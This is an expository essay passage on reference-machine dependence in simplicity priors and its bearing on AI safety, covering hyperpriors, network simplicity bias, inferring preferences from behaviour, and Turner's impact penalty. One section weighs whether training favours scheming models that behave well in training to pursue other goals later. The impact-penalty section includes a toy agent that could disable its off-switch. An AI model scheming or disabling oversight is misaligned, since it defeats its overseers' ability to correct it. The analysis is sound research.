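Müller had hoped to use an asymmetry in how easily machines emulate each other. A rigged machine can emulate an ordinary one with a one-bit prefix, but the ordinary machine may need a very long prefix to emulate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to emulate. To measure this, Müller defines a random walk over all universal machines. Once a machine has read one bit, it acts as a new machine on the rest of the input. The walk starts at some universal machine, feeds it a random bit and moves to the resulting machine, choosing only among universal ones. If the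 walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging over machines with these shares as weights would then give each string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

The walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution over machines. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines M_1, M_2, …, in which M_i reads i bits and hands over to an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0. Otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The walk therefore stays on the chain with probability 1/2 at the first stage, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that a walk that reaches M_1 has at least a 28.8% chance of never returning, so the long-run share of time spent at any machine is zero.

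Some smaller sets of machines have a stable pattern, but Müller knows of no interesting example. If a set has a stable pattern, so does every relabelled version of it, which means there is no unique natural set. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for the same reason. For instance, a description of a box of gas may list either the particles' positions or their velocities first, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order.

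The theorems cover only Müller's random walk, and the general conclusion rests on the relabelling argument. It's fair to object that a rule that swaps exactly two long strings is contrived, because it has to contain both strings when written in a familiar language. But that judgement uses the familiar language as its standard, which is what the search was meant to justify. The objection is good enough for catching crude rigging, but it doesn't help with a difference of 50 bits between two languages that people already use.

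### Small constants by design

Another idea is to prefer the machine on which the standard theorems hold with the smallest constants. Bauwens and colleagues show how to build one. Suppose a proof requires the output of some algorithm A to be hardly more complex than its input. The designer gives the machine a command that applies A, so the shortest program for the output is at most one command longer than the shortest program for the input. Ten-bit commands leave room for about a hundred such algorithms, and the rules about pairs of strings then hold with constants of 20 and 30 bits, plus some logarithmic terms.

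They want explicit constants for proofs in combinatorics, and the method suits that purpose. But small constants are not evidence that a machine is neutral, because the method lets a designer get them for any algorithm on the list. If T is on the list, the machine has small constants and also gives short descriptions to catastrophic copies of value functions.

Machines can also differ in ways that don't fade for long strings. Suppose a program can look up whether any given string is incompressible on a universal machine U. An earlier result showed that for some choices of U, these lookups are enough to solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) in polynomial time. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs a universal machine for which they aren't enough. The construction applies to the version of the theory in which programs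 need not be self-delimiting. Requiring the machine to be universal therefore doesn't settle even some questions that involve no particular string.

### Averaging over machines

Instead of choosing one machine, one might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine U_i a weight H(U_i), called a hyperprior, and defines

P_H(x) = Σ H(U_i) P_(U_i)(x).

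Young proves that averaging over machines gives exactly the same set of priors as taking the Solomonoff prior of a single machine. Putting 99.9% of the hyperprior on the rigged U_10 from the table above would again put the estimated chance of catastrophe close to 1. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. The theorem does narrow the search for natural machines, because it means that a useful class of machines can't allow arbitrary weights over all machines.

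The hyperprior is more useful for learning from a collection of separate documents, as language models do. Each document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability the machine gave that document, so machines that predict the collection well gain weight relative to the others. If the true source of the documents starts with weight H, the total excess error in bits stays below −log2 H, however many documents there are. Even a starting weight of 2^(−747) adds an average of less than a thousandth of a bit of error per document over a million documents.

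This removes much of the arbitrariness in predicting more documents of the same kind. It doesn't help with a dangerous goal that produces perfect behaviour in training, because that goal and the intended one fit the data equally well.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders' standard answer to the first objection is that all Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can rely on both answers at once.

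The predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge because none of the priors gives probability zero to anything that another gives a positive probability. Any computable predictor, however, gives probability zero to some computable sequence, even though every Solomonoff prior gives that sequence a positive probability. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 by constructing such a sequence for any given predictor. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. Because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its probability for the sequence so far at least halves with every bit, and its probability for the whole sequence is zero.

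Two computable approximations can rule out different sequences, so the agreement theorem no longer applies to them. Neth draws on a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. Neth also doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute, so he is sceptical that an agent could hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to calculate with it.

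The argument shows that practical approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, not that they usually disagree. Two programs that give some weight to every hypothesis on the same finite list will normally converge. But a neural network is a computable predictor, so anyone who models training as approximate Solomonoff induction can't assume that the theorem that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data also applies to the network.

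The relevant evidence about dangerous goals may also be missing. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts asteroid impacts with some estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI. Every period without an impact is evidence about the impact rate, so enough observation overrides any initial estimate. Good behaviour in training, however, is not evidence against a goal that would cause the same behaviour.

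### Using the network's own bias

Cross suggests choosing a universal machine whose bias matches that of a real learning algorithm. One can also measure the algorithm's bias directly. A neural network starts with random parameters, the numbers that training later adjusts. Let P(f) be the probability that these random parameters make the network compute a function f. Then −log2 P(f) serves as a description length for f, with the network as the description language. This length depends on how engineers build and initialise the network, which is a matter of fact.

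This measure adds up all the parameter settings that give the same function, much as Solomonoff's prior adds up all the programs that print the same string. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that any good measure of simplicity should do this, since many programs make arbitrary choices that don't affect the result, such as where to put the origin of a coordinate system. It therefore counts two 17-bit programs for a function as equal to one 16-bit program. The measure still depends on a language, though for networks the architecture and the distribution of initial parameters take its place.

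*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits can record the network's output for every combination, and there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers sampled random parameters and measured the complexity of the resulting strings with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, as a file compressor does. All the high-probability functions had low complexity.

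Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used networks with the same seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Each unit applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and the initial weights came from a bell curve whose width, σ, ranged from 1 to 8. A large σ puts tanh networks into a chaotic regime, where the bias is weaker. They sampled random parameters 100 million times for each setting.

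At σ = 1, the probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this didn't make up for the far greater number of complex ones.

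The difference carried over to training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test. At σ = 1, the networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. At σ = 8, they typically learned functions more complex than the target and predicted much worse when the target was simple. Networks at both settings predicted badly when the target was very complex.

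These results can be roughly compared with translation constants. An average function has probability 3 × 10^(−39), so the simplest functions at σ = 8 have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), or 45 bits in the network's own code. At σ = 1, the nearly flat distribution over levels of complexity suggests a probability of around one in a hundred, or about 7 bits. Changing the width of the initial weights therefore changes the description length of the simplest functions by nearly 40 bits, even though the whole record of what the network does is only 128 bits long.

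The bias therefore varies with the design of the network, though not with every detail. When Mingard and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, a common alternative that sets negative values to zero, the bias barely changed with σ and was close to that of tanh at σ = 1. They regard σ = 8 as an artificial case, and found similar results with other measures of complexity. They don't address why some architectures learn better than others. Young describes a 2024 experiment that bears indirectly on this question. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences produced by a universal machine, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, predicted the sequences best.

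Measuring a small risk this way is difficult. A sample of 100 million random networks will usually miss any function with a probability below 10^(−8) (about 27 bits), and a large language model computes functions far too complicated to list in a table. Using the network's own code removes the need to choose a reference machine, but nobody can simply read the probability of a dangerous goal from that code.

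### Are scheming goals simpler?

Some researchers argue that a bias towards simplicity makes training likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training because it expects that doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give a capable system this reason to behave well, so training could produce whichever such goal is simplest. The goal the developers intended is only one possibility and may take many bits to specify. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has made this argument using a notion of simplicity close to description length.

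The choice of language matters here because a schemer and a well-intentioned system can behave identically in training, so their relative probability then depends on the prior. If the intended goal takes 500 bits to describe and the simplest scheming goal takes 50, a simplicity prior makes that scheming goal 2^450 times as probable as the intended one. But a translation constant of several hundred bits could remove most of that gap or reverse it, so figures from an unspecified reference machine can't support the argument.

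The gap may be much smaller in the encoding an actual network uses. By the time a large model has goals, it may already have learned a concept of what its developers want, and training then only needs to point to that concept. If the model has a million concepts, a plain index to any of them takes about 20 bits. Some concepts could have shorter indexes, but the difference would be at most those 20 bits, a factor of about a million, compared with 2^450 in the original argument. A schemer must also work out why good behaviour serves its goal, which may need extra machinery.

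Defenders of the argument can reply that the model's concept of the intended goal might be slightly wrong, so that training points to a proxy that only resembles it. The training signal may also reward something other than what the developers want, in which case even an accurate pointer to what training rewards would point to the wrong goal. How much these replies matter depends on which concepts the model has learned and when, which can't be determined by counting bits in some standard programming language.

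The experiments on small networks also make it harder to infer "more likely" from "simpler". At σ = 1, each simple function was far more probable than each complex one, but the total probability was spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. The chance of scheming is the sum of the chances of all scheming goals, so it is not enough to compare the simplest one with the intended goal. Adding them up could strengthen the case for expecting schemers, since many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme.

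The experiments also measured the simplicity of a network's behaviour, whereas the argument is about the simplicity of its goal. A planner whose goal has a very short description may produce long, irregular behaviour, which a Lempel–Ziv method would rate as complex. The behaviour of a system that always acts well may also be simpler than that of a system that acts well except when it has a good opportunity not to. If so, the kind of bias that Mingard and colleagues found could make schemers less likely.

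## Inferring human preferences with Occam's razor

Instead of writing down what people value, developers could let an AI watch what people do and infer their goals from the simplest explanation. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity can't make this inference work. Their argument differs from the earlier ones about rigged machines because they claim that the inferred goals are wrong in every reasonable language, so choosing the language more carefully wouldn't help.

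### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An AI that only copied people would repeat their mistakes. To do better, or to help people in situations they have never faced, it needs to know what they were trying to achieve. Many methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a project will take. A method that treats a repeated mistake as a choice will conclude that the person wanted its result.

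Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, which captures all the person's rationality, habits and biases, turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, so it can't learn more by observing the person.

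Any reward is compatible with any policy. Given π and R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. The AI also cannot guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

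For example, suppose someone drinks water at home and wine at parties. A friend thinks this person would always rather have water but gives in to company. If a reward only has to rank the two drinks in each place, there are four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are 4^4 = 256 planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. For each reward, 64 planners produce the observed behaviour. An AI that initially considered all pairs equally likely would still give each reward a probability of one quarter after learning the person's whole policy.

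### Five explanations of the same behaviour

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is a simplicity prior, which here favours pairs that a short program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann point to three "degenerate" pairs that can be built from any policy:

- The indifferent planner p_π, which outputs π for every reward, with a reward of zero for everything.
- The greedy planner p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward R_π, which gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else.
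- The anti-greedy planner −p_g, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward −R_π.

Any pair (p, R) also has a negated version (−p, −R), where −p maps each reward to the policy that p gives for the negative of that reward. Both pairs give the same policy because the two minus signs cancel.

For the person who drinks wine only at parties, this gives five explanations:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising that reward would serve |
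|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | Takes the better drink at home, follows the crowd at parties | Water is better in both places | Water in both places |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy regardless | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the better drink | 1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Water at home, wine at parties |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the worse drink | −1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Wine at home, water at parties |
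| Negated version of the friend's | Takes the worse drink at home, follows the crowd at parties | Water is worse in both places | Wine in both places |

All five predict the person's behaviour perfectly, yet between them they recommend every possible policy to the AI.

### Why every reasonable language has the problem

A short program can convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one by running the planner on the reward to get the policy, then wrapping the policy in one of the three forms above. Another short program negates both parts of a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these four conversions adds more than c bits to a pair's description length. In ordinary programming languages, each conversion takes a few lines, so c can be small compared with the length of a description of a person.

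Now let L be a c-reasonable language and let m be the length of the shortest pair compatible with π. Converting that pair into the indifferent one costs at most c bits, so

K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ m + c.

The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Since no compatible pair is shorter than m, all three are within c bits of the minimum. Negating a pair also adds at most c bits to its length. Negating it again restores the original, so the lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

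The proof doesn't use the invariance theorem. The length of this person's description might differ by 100,000 bits between two languages, but in each language the degenerate pairs would still be within c bits of the shortest pair. Even if someone found a natural reference machine, the result would apply to it, provided short programs on that machine could run a planner, ignore an input and change a sign.

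### The part that is a conjecture

A pair within c bits of the shortest isn't necessarily the shortest. Under a simplicity prior, a conversion that adds 20 bits makes the new pair about a million times less probable than the original. If the pair that people would endorse were the shortest, an AI that chose the shortest would be right. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim, which they label a conjecture, that in a reasonable language the endorsed pair is not close to the minimum length.

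One of their reasons is that human biases take many bits to describe. In a study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But this doesn't establish the conjecture, which requires the endorsed pair to contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. The policy already includes what people pay, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it.

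Armstrong and Mindermann's other evidence is more directly relevant. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect the values people report. If the same behaviour supports different judgements about what was a mistake, then specifying one set of judgements adds information beyond the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that thousands of years of study have produced no simple procedure for separating people's preferences from their errors.

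*Preferences and biases, the information argument* says that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. More exactly, the endorsed pair determines the policy and also, for every state, how far the person's choice falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs, that list of shortfalls is trivial. So the endorsed pair is longer than the degenerate ones by at least the number of bits needed to compute the list from the policy, give or take a constant. If a 200-bit program could find people's mistakes in a record of their behaviour, the gap might be only a few hundred bits. Nobody has written such a program of any length, which is some evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

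The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose an AI gives weight w to the endorsed pair and 1 − w to its negation. The expected reward is wR − (1 − w)R = (2w − 1)R, so the AI pursues what the person wants if w is above one half and the opposite if w is below it. A one-bit difference in description length is enough to decide which, and two ordinary languages could easily differ by that much. Economists maximise utility functions, while control engineers minimise cost functions. A language with a built-in command for minimising would slightly shorten the description of a person as minimising the negated reward.

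Changing the description language can therefore change which wrong explanation counts as simplest, but if the conjecture is true, the right explanation isn't the simplest in any reasonable language.

### Building the answer into the language

Some languages do give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could encode the endorsed pair as the string "0" and give every other pair an extremely long encoding. This is the rigged machine from the first section. It isn't c-reasonable for any small c, because converting the one-bit endorsed pair into the indifferent pair takes about as many bits as an ordinary description of the person's whole policy.

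A less lopsided language would put the endorsed pair in a library that any program can call. The conversions would then be short, making the language c-reasonable, but the endorsed pair would still be the shortest. The definition of c-reasonable is therefore too weak to support the conjecture, which needs a definition that excludes languages with human psychology built in. The designer of either language would also have to know the endorsed pair already, so there would be nothing left to infer.

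### Does the argument also rule out physics?

Physicists use Occam's razor to split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions. Degenerate splits are possible here too, such as an empty initial state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. If the argument about preferences works, it might seem that physicists can't learn the laws of nature either.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful, so a scientist can adopt either. Rewards that predict the same human behaviour aren't interchangeable, because the AI will act on the reward. This answer is incomplete. People also use physical laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and a law that merely lists events can't help with that. But physicists can often create those circumstances and see what happens. In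 Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the policy already includes the person's response to every circumstance, so no further experiment on behaviour could tell the rewards apart.

### Counting computation time

A different measure of complexity might exclude the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, looks inefficient because it has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length. With 1,000 actions, the greedy pair takes about 1,000 times as long to run as the policy, but this adds only about ten bits. Another of their measures adds the running time itself, which could make the greedy pair's complexity very high.

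Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, because its planner doesn't use the reward and runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair can also be made fast if its planner has access to the reward's program. The planner checks whether that program has the form "1 for whatever π does" and, if so, runs π once.

Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because the indifferent pair has a very short reward and the greedy pair has a very short planner. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But someone could divide the length between planner and reward in any proportion by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

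### Looking inside the agent

The same behaviour can come from different algorithms, so it might help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both algorithms lead her to call.

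Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm and knew what its variables stood for could tell these apart. For a human brain, they would have to know which activity represents the chance of winning. Even that may not be enough. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine that starts by pressing one button and changes to the other each time an outsider presses a switch. That is its whole algorithm, but the machine could still want to press the first button and be forced to stop, want to press the second and be set free, or have its wants changed by the switch.

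### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information has to come from normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation alone. Examples are "anchoring is a mistake" and "this apparent preference is genuine." The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

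It is unclear how many assumptions an AI would need. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that everyday examples would supply much of what it needs. If someone uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, that is a reason to discard a large class of harmful rewards. Armstrong replies that a great many wrong rewards would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward by hand. Each example does exclude a whole class of rewards, as the commenter says, but only if we assume that the person wasn't making a mistake, which is itself a normative assumption.

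An easier method might be to refer the AI to assumptions that people have already written down. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests telling an AI that understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The instruction is short because the AI already has the concepts it refers to. In a talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work, getting an AI able to use this research, might be the hardest part. But the AI's view of what people want would then depend partly on psychologists' views about which behaviour is biased.

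### What later work can recover

Most later research assumes something about the planner and asks how much of the reward then follows. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem in economics and machine learning. In the standard model, people choose better actions more often, according to a known formula. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If r is one of them and h is any function of the state, so is

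r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor. The extra terms pay the person for entering states with high h and charge them for leaving, so they don't affect which action is best. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) establishes that behaviour identifies the reward only up to changes of this kind. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the probability of each action, which, like the greedy pair, simply rewards people for doing what they do.

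Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by observing the same person in two environments whose dynamics differ enough, which fixes the reward up to a constant. This method works only by assuming a known planner, so it doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where the indifferent planner can reproduce the person's behaviour in any number of environments.

With suitable assumptions, inferring preferences from behavior can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so researchers could infer from their serves how the players thought serve direction affected their chances.

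The assumption about the planner also determines how much detail an observer can recover about preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero, it can learn at most which action is best. If it assumes that the learner comes to choose each action with a probability that depends on the action's reward, it can also estimate the size of the rewards, up to a constant, because how often the learner picks a worse action then shows how much worse that action is.

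Assuming the wrong planner can badly distort the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and examines which errors each model can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises several results on such errors, including one showing that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

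Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and supply the missing information as data. They collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, then train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour without specifying a planner. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. They prove that with enough data the method approaches the best possible inference, provided new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Such training data can be collected for a robot arm with a known target, but nobody has a set of human lives labelled with what each person really wanted.

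More unlabelled behaviour doesn't help, because more data can't separate hypotheses that make identical predictions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that would produce the same personal records but in which the person would prefer different actions. It proves that a system that sees only the records is wrong at least half the time in at least one of these worlds. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar ambiguity in an agent's whole model of the world, and examines what an AI might do in new situations given that uncertainty.

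The simplest account of human behaviour may not contain a reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people mostly complete patterns learned from their society, and that preferences result from this process instead of causing it. It presents this account as simpler than rational-choice theories, which need a mechanism for maximising utility and a separate utility function for every context. On this view, something close to the indifferent planner is a serious theory of how people behave, but it gives an AI no reward to maximise.

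## An impact penalty that weights goals by description length

An AI that can't work out what people want might still do them little harm if it changes little. Designers can encourage this by subtracting an impact penalty from the AI's objective, in proportion to how much its actions change the world or what anyone can achieve in it. The hard part is deciding what counts as a change. Some proposals compare lists of world variables, and one, relative reachability, measures which states the agent can still reach. In 2018, Alex Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue goals in general.

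The method relies on damage tending to interfere with many goals at once. A factory robot that breaks a machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget the machine could make, including the kind the robot's designers intended. A robot that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which is right. Turner's first version covered every goal that a program can describe and weighted the goals by description length, so the penalty depends on the choice of reference machine.

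### The penalty and its unit

In this version a goal is a utility function u, a program that gives every sequence of the agent's actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The attainable utility Q_u is the highest expected score the agent could get if it turned to pursuing u for a fixed number of steps, according to its own model of the world. For an action a, let

D_u(a) = |Q_u after a − Q_u after doing nothing|.

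The penalty adds up these changes over all computable utility functions:

Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) D_u(a),

where ℓ(u) is the description length of u. Gains count as much as losses. Spending a resource makes some goals harder to achieve, while seizing resources makes many goals easier, and Turner wanted to discourage both.

The sum means little by itself, so Turner measured it in paperclips. He imagined a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit, and the designers allow the agent a budget of N such units. From the agent's main utility they subtract the scaled penalty

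S(a) = Penalty(a) / (N × Penalty(unit)).

The main utility lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the formula contains a safety criterion that rules out any action with S above 1. The agent may take an action with S below 1 if the gain in main utility makes up for the penalty. Turner advised starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent did something useful.

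He illustrated the method with tiny worlds that had only a few goals, all equally weighted, with N = 1 and the impact unit set at 0.5. In one, the agent wants a certain square painted and can paint it by knocking over a bucket. The four goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in a closet and being outside it. Spilling the paint rules out only the unpainted square, so the penalty is 1/4 and S is 1/2. The agent gains 1 and loses 1/2, so it spills the paint. But this choice depends on the weights. If the unpainted square had more than half of the total weight, S would be above 1 and the agent would do nothing. A description only about 1.6 bits shorter than each of the others would give it that much weight.

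In another example, the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off, and it can disable the switch. The three goals are to be in the left, middle or right square. The agent can't achieve any of them once it is off, so disabling the switch raises each attainable utility by 0.95. The penalty is 0.95 and S is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The weights make no difference here, because any weighted average of the three equal increases is 0.95.

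### What Turner claimed about representation

Turner listed properties that an impact measure should have and judged that his measure probably or provably had all of them. One was ontology invariance, meaning that the result shouldn't depend on how the agent encodes the world.

This is partly right. The formula has no terms for vases or particles, and it sums over every computable utility function, so changing the language can't add or remove goals, though it does change ℓ(u) and therefore the weights.

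The measure also depends on how designers divide behaviour into actions. Turner showed that dividing a plan into finer steps can raise its total penalty but never lower it. If one step raises a goal's attainable utility by 0.1 and the next lowers it by 0.1, the two steps contribute 0.2 before weighting, while a single action with the same result contributes nothing. Turner later thought he had found a version without this problem.

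Turner's argument that the measure is robust also relies on description length. If people judge that an action has a large impact for a reason that doesn't depend on complicated human values, that reason presumably has a short description. It therefore also applies under many other utility functions, and the change will show up under those too. *Value Impact*, from a later series of his posts, gives the example of a disaster that threatens both people and robots that care only about hoarding pebbles. The disaster matters to the robots too, because they can't hoard pebbles if they are destroyed.

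Turner suspected that the content of the goals hardly mattered, because power helps with almost any goal, whether it takes the form of resources, freedom to act or staying switched on. An action that changes the agent's power therefore changes nearly all its attainable utilities together.

In this argument, whether an action affects many goals depends on how the world works, but whether those goals have most of the weight depends on the reference machine. Goals that share a short reason for caring about an event may still have long descriptions.

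### How far a change of language can move the penalty

Turner didn't calculate how much the scaled penalty could change with the language, but two bounds that he doesn't give follow easily from his formula.

Suppose each utility function's description lengths in two languages differ by at most c bits. Switching languages then changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c. At worst, the switch multiplies Penalty(a) by 2^c and divides the impact unit by 2^c, so S changes by a factor of at most 2^(2c). If the translation constants in the two directions differ, their sum replaces 2c. For the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, that sum is 747 bits, so the bound is a factor of about 10^225. The invariance theorem alone guarantees that S stays within a factor of two only if c is at most half a bit.

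The other bound doesn't involve c. Suppose the unit action changes every attainable utility at least slightly, and let r_u = D_u(a)/D_u(unit), which is the action's effect on u measured in paperclips. Writing w_u for the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), we get

Penalty(a)/Penalty(unit) = Σ w_u D_u(unit) r_u / Σ w_u D_u(unit).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios r_u, so whatever the weights, S lies between the smallest ratio and the largest, each divided by N. The penalty therefore forbids the action in every language if all the ratios are above N, and in no language if all are below N. The choice of language can change the verdict only if some ratios are above N and others below.

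For example, suppose there are two goals and N = 10. The action changes u1 by 0.5 and u2 by 0.001, and the unit action changes both by 0.001. The ratios are 500 and 1, so S must lie between 0.1 and 50. The table shows what happens as the language shifts weight towards u2, with each bit doubling the weight of u2 relative to u1:

| Bits shifted towards u2 | Scaled penalty S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
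| 0 | 25 | Forbidden |
| 5 | 1.6 | Forbidden |
| 6 | 0.87 | Allowed |
| 10 | 0.15 | Allowed |
| 20 | 0.10 | Allowed |

Six bits are enough to reverse the verdict. A language can shift 20 bits of weight just by lengthening u1 by ten bits and shortening u2 by ten. The first bound would then allow S to change by a factor of about a million, but S changes by a factor of only 250 because the ratios allow no more.

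If the action changes u2 by 0.3 instead of 0.001, the ratios become 500 and 300. S then lies between 30 and 50 on any reference machine, and even a shift of 747 bits leaves the action forbidden. When the verdict is stable, it is because the action affects the goals similarly, as Turner's idea of power as a common currency would suggest, and the invariance theorem contributes almost nothing to that stability.

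### Goals that respond to everything

The ratios vary widely over the full set of computable utility functions. Constant functions cause no problem, because they add nothing to either penalty. But some functions respond only to one particular event. If the action affects such a goal and the unit action doesn't, the ratio has no upper limit. If only the unit action affects it, the ratio is zero. The second bound therefore allows any value of S for the full set, and the result depends on how much weight these contrived goals have.

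*Value Impact* argues that contrived goals make up a small share of all goals under any reasonable way of counting. In the discussion below it, Turner expected that a natural event would affect either nearly all agents or very few. His example of an unnatural event was a rule that shuts down every agent whose goal's encoding starts with 0. Turner's expectation is plausible, but the share of goals that an event affects depends on how one counts them, and counting them under a simplicity prior requires choosing a reference machine.

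Even a small share matters, because the formula divides by the impact unit, which is very small. Turner recognised that some goals add to the penalty whenever the agent does anything at all. He expected the impact unit to correct for this, since such goals would change by the same amount under every action. Subtracting the unit would cancel an equal change, but dividing by it doesn't. Suppose ordinary goals change by 0.5 under a drastic action and by 0.001 under the unit action, while contrived goals change by 1 under both. With N = 10 and no contrived goals, S is 50. If contrived goals have 1% of the weight, S falls to 4.6, and if they have 10%, it falls to about 0.55. The verdict reverses when their share passes roughly 5%. Nobody has measured this share in any real language.

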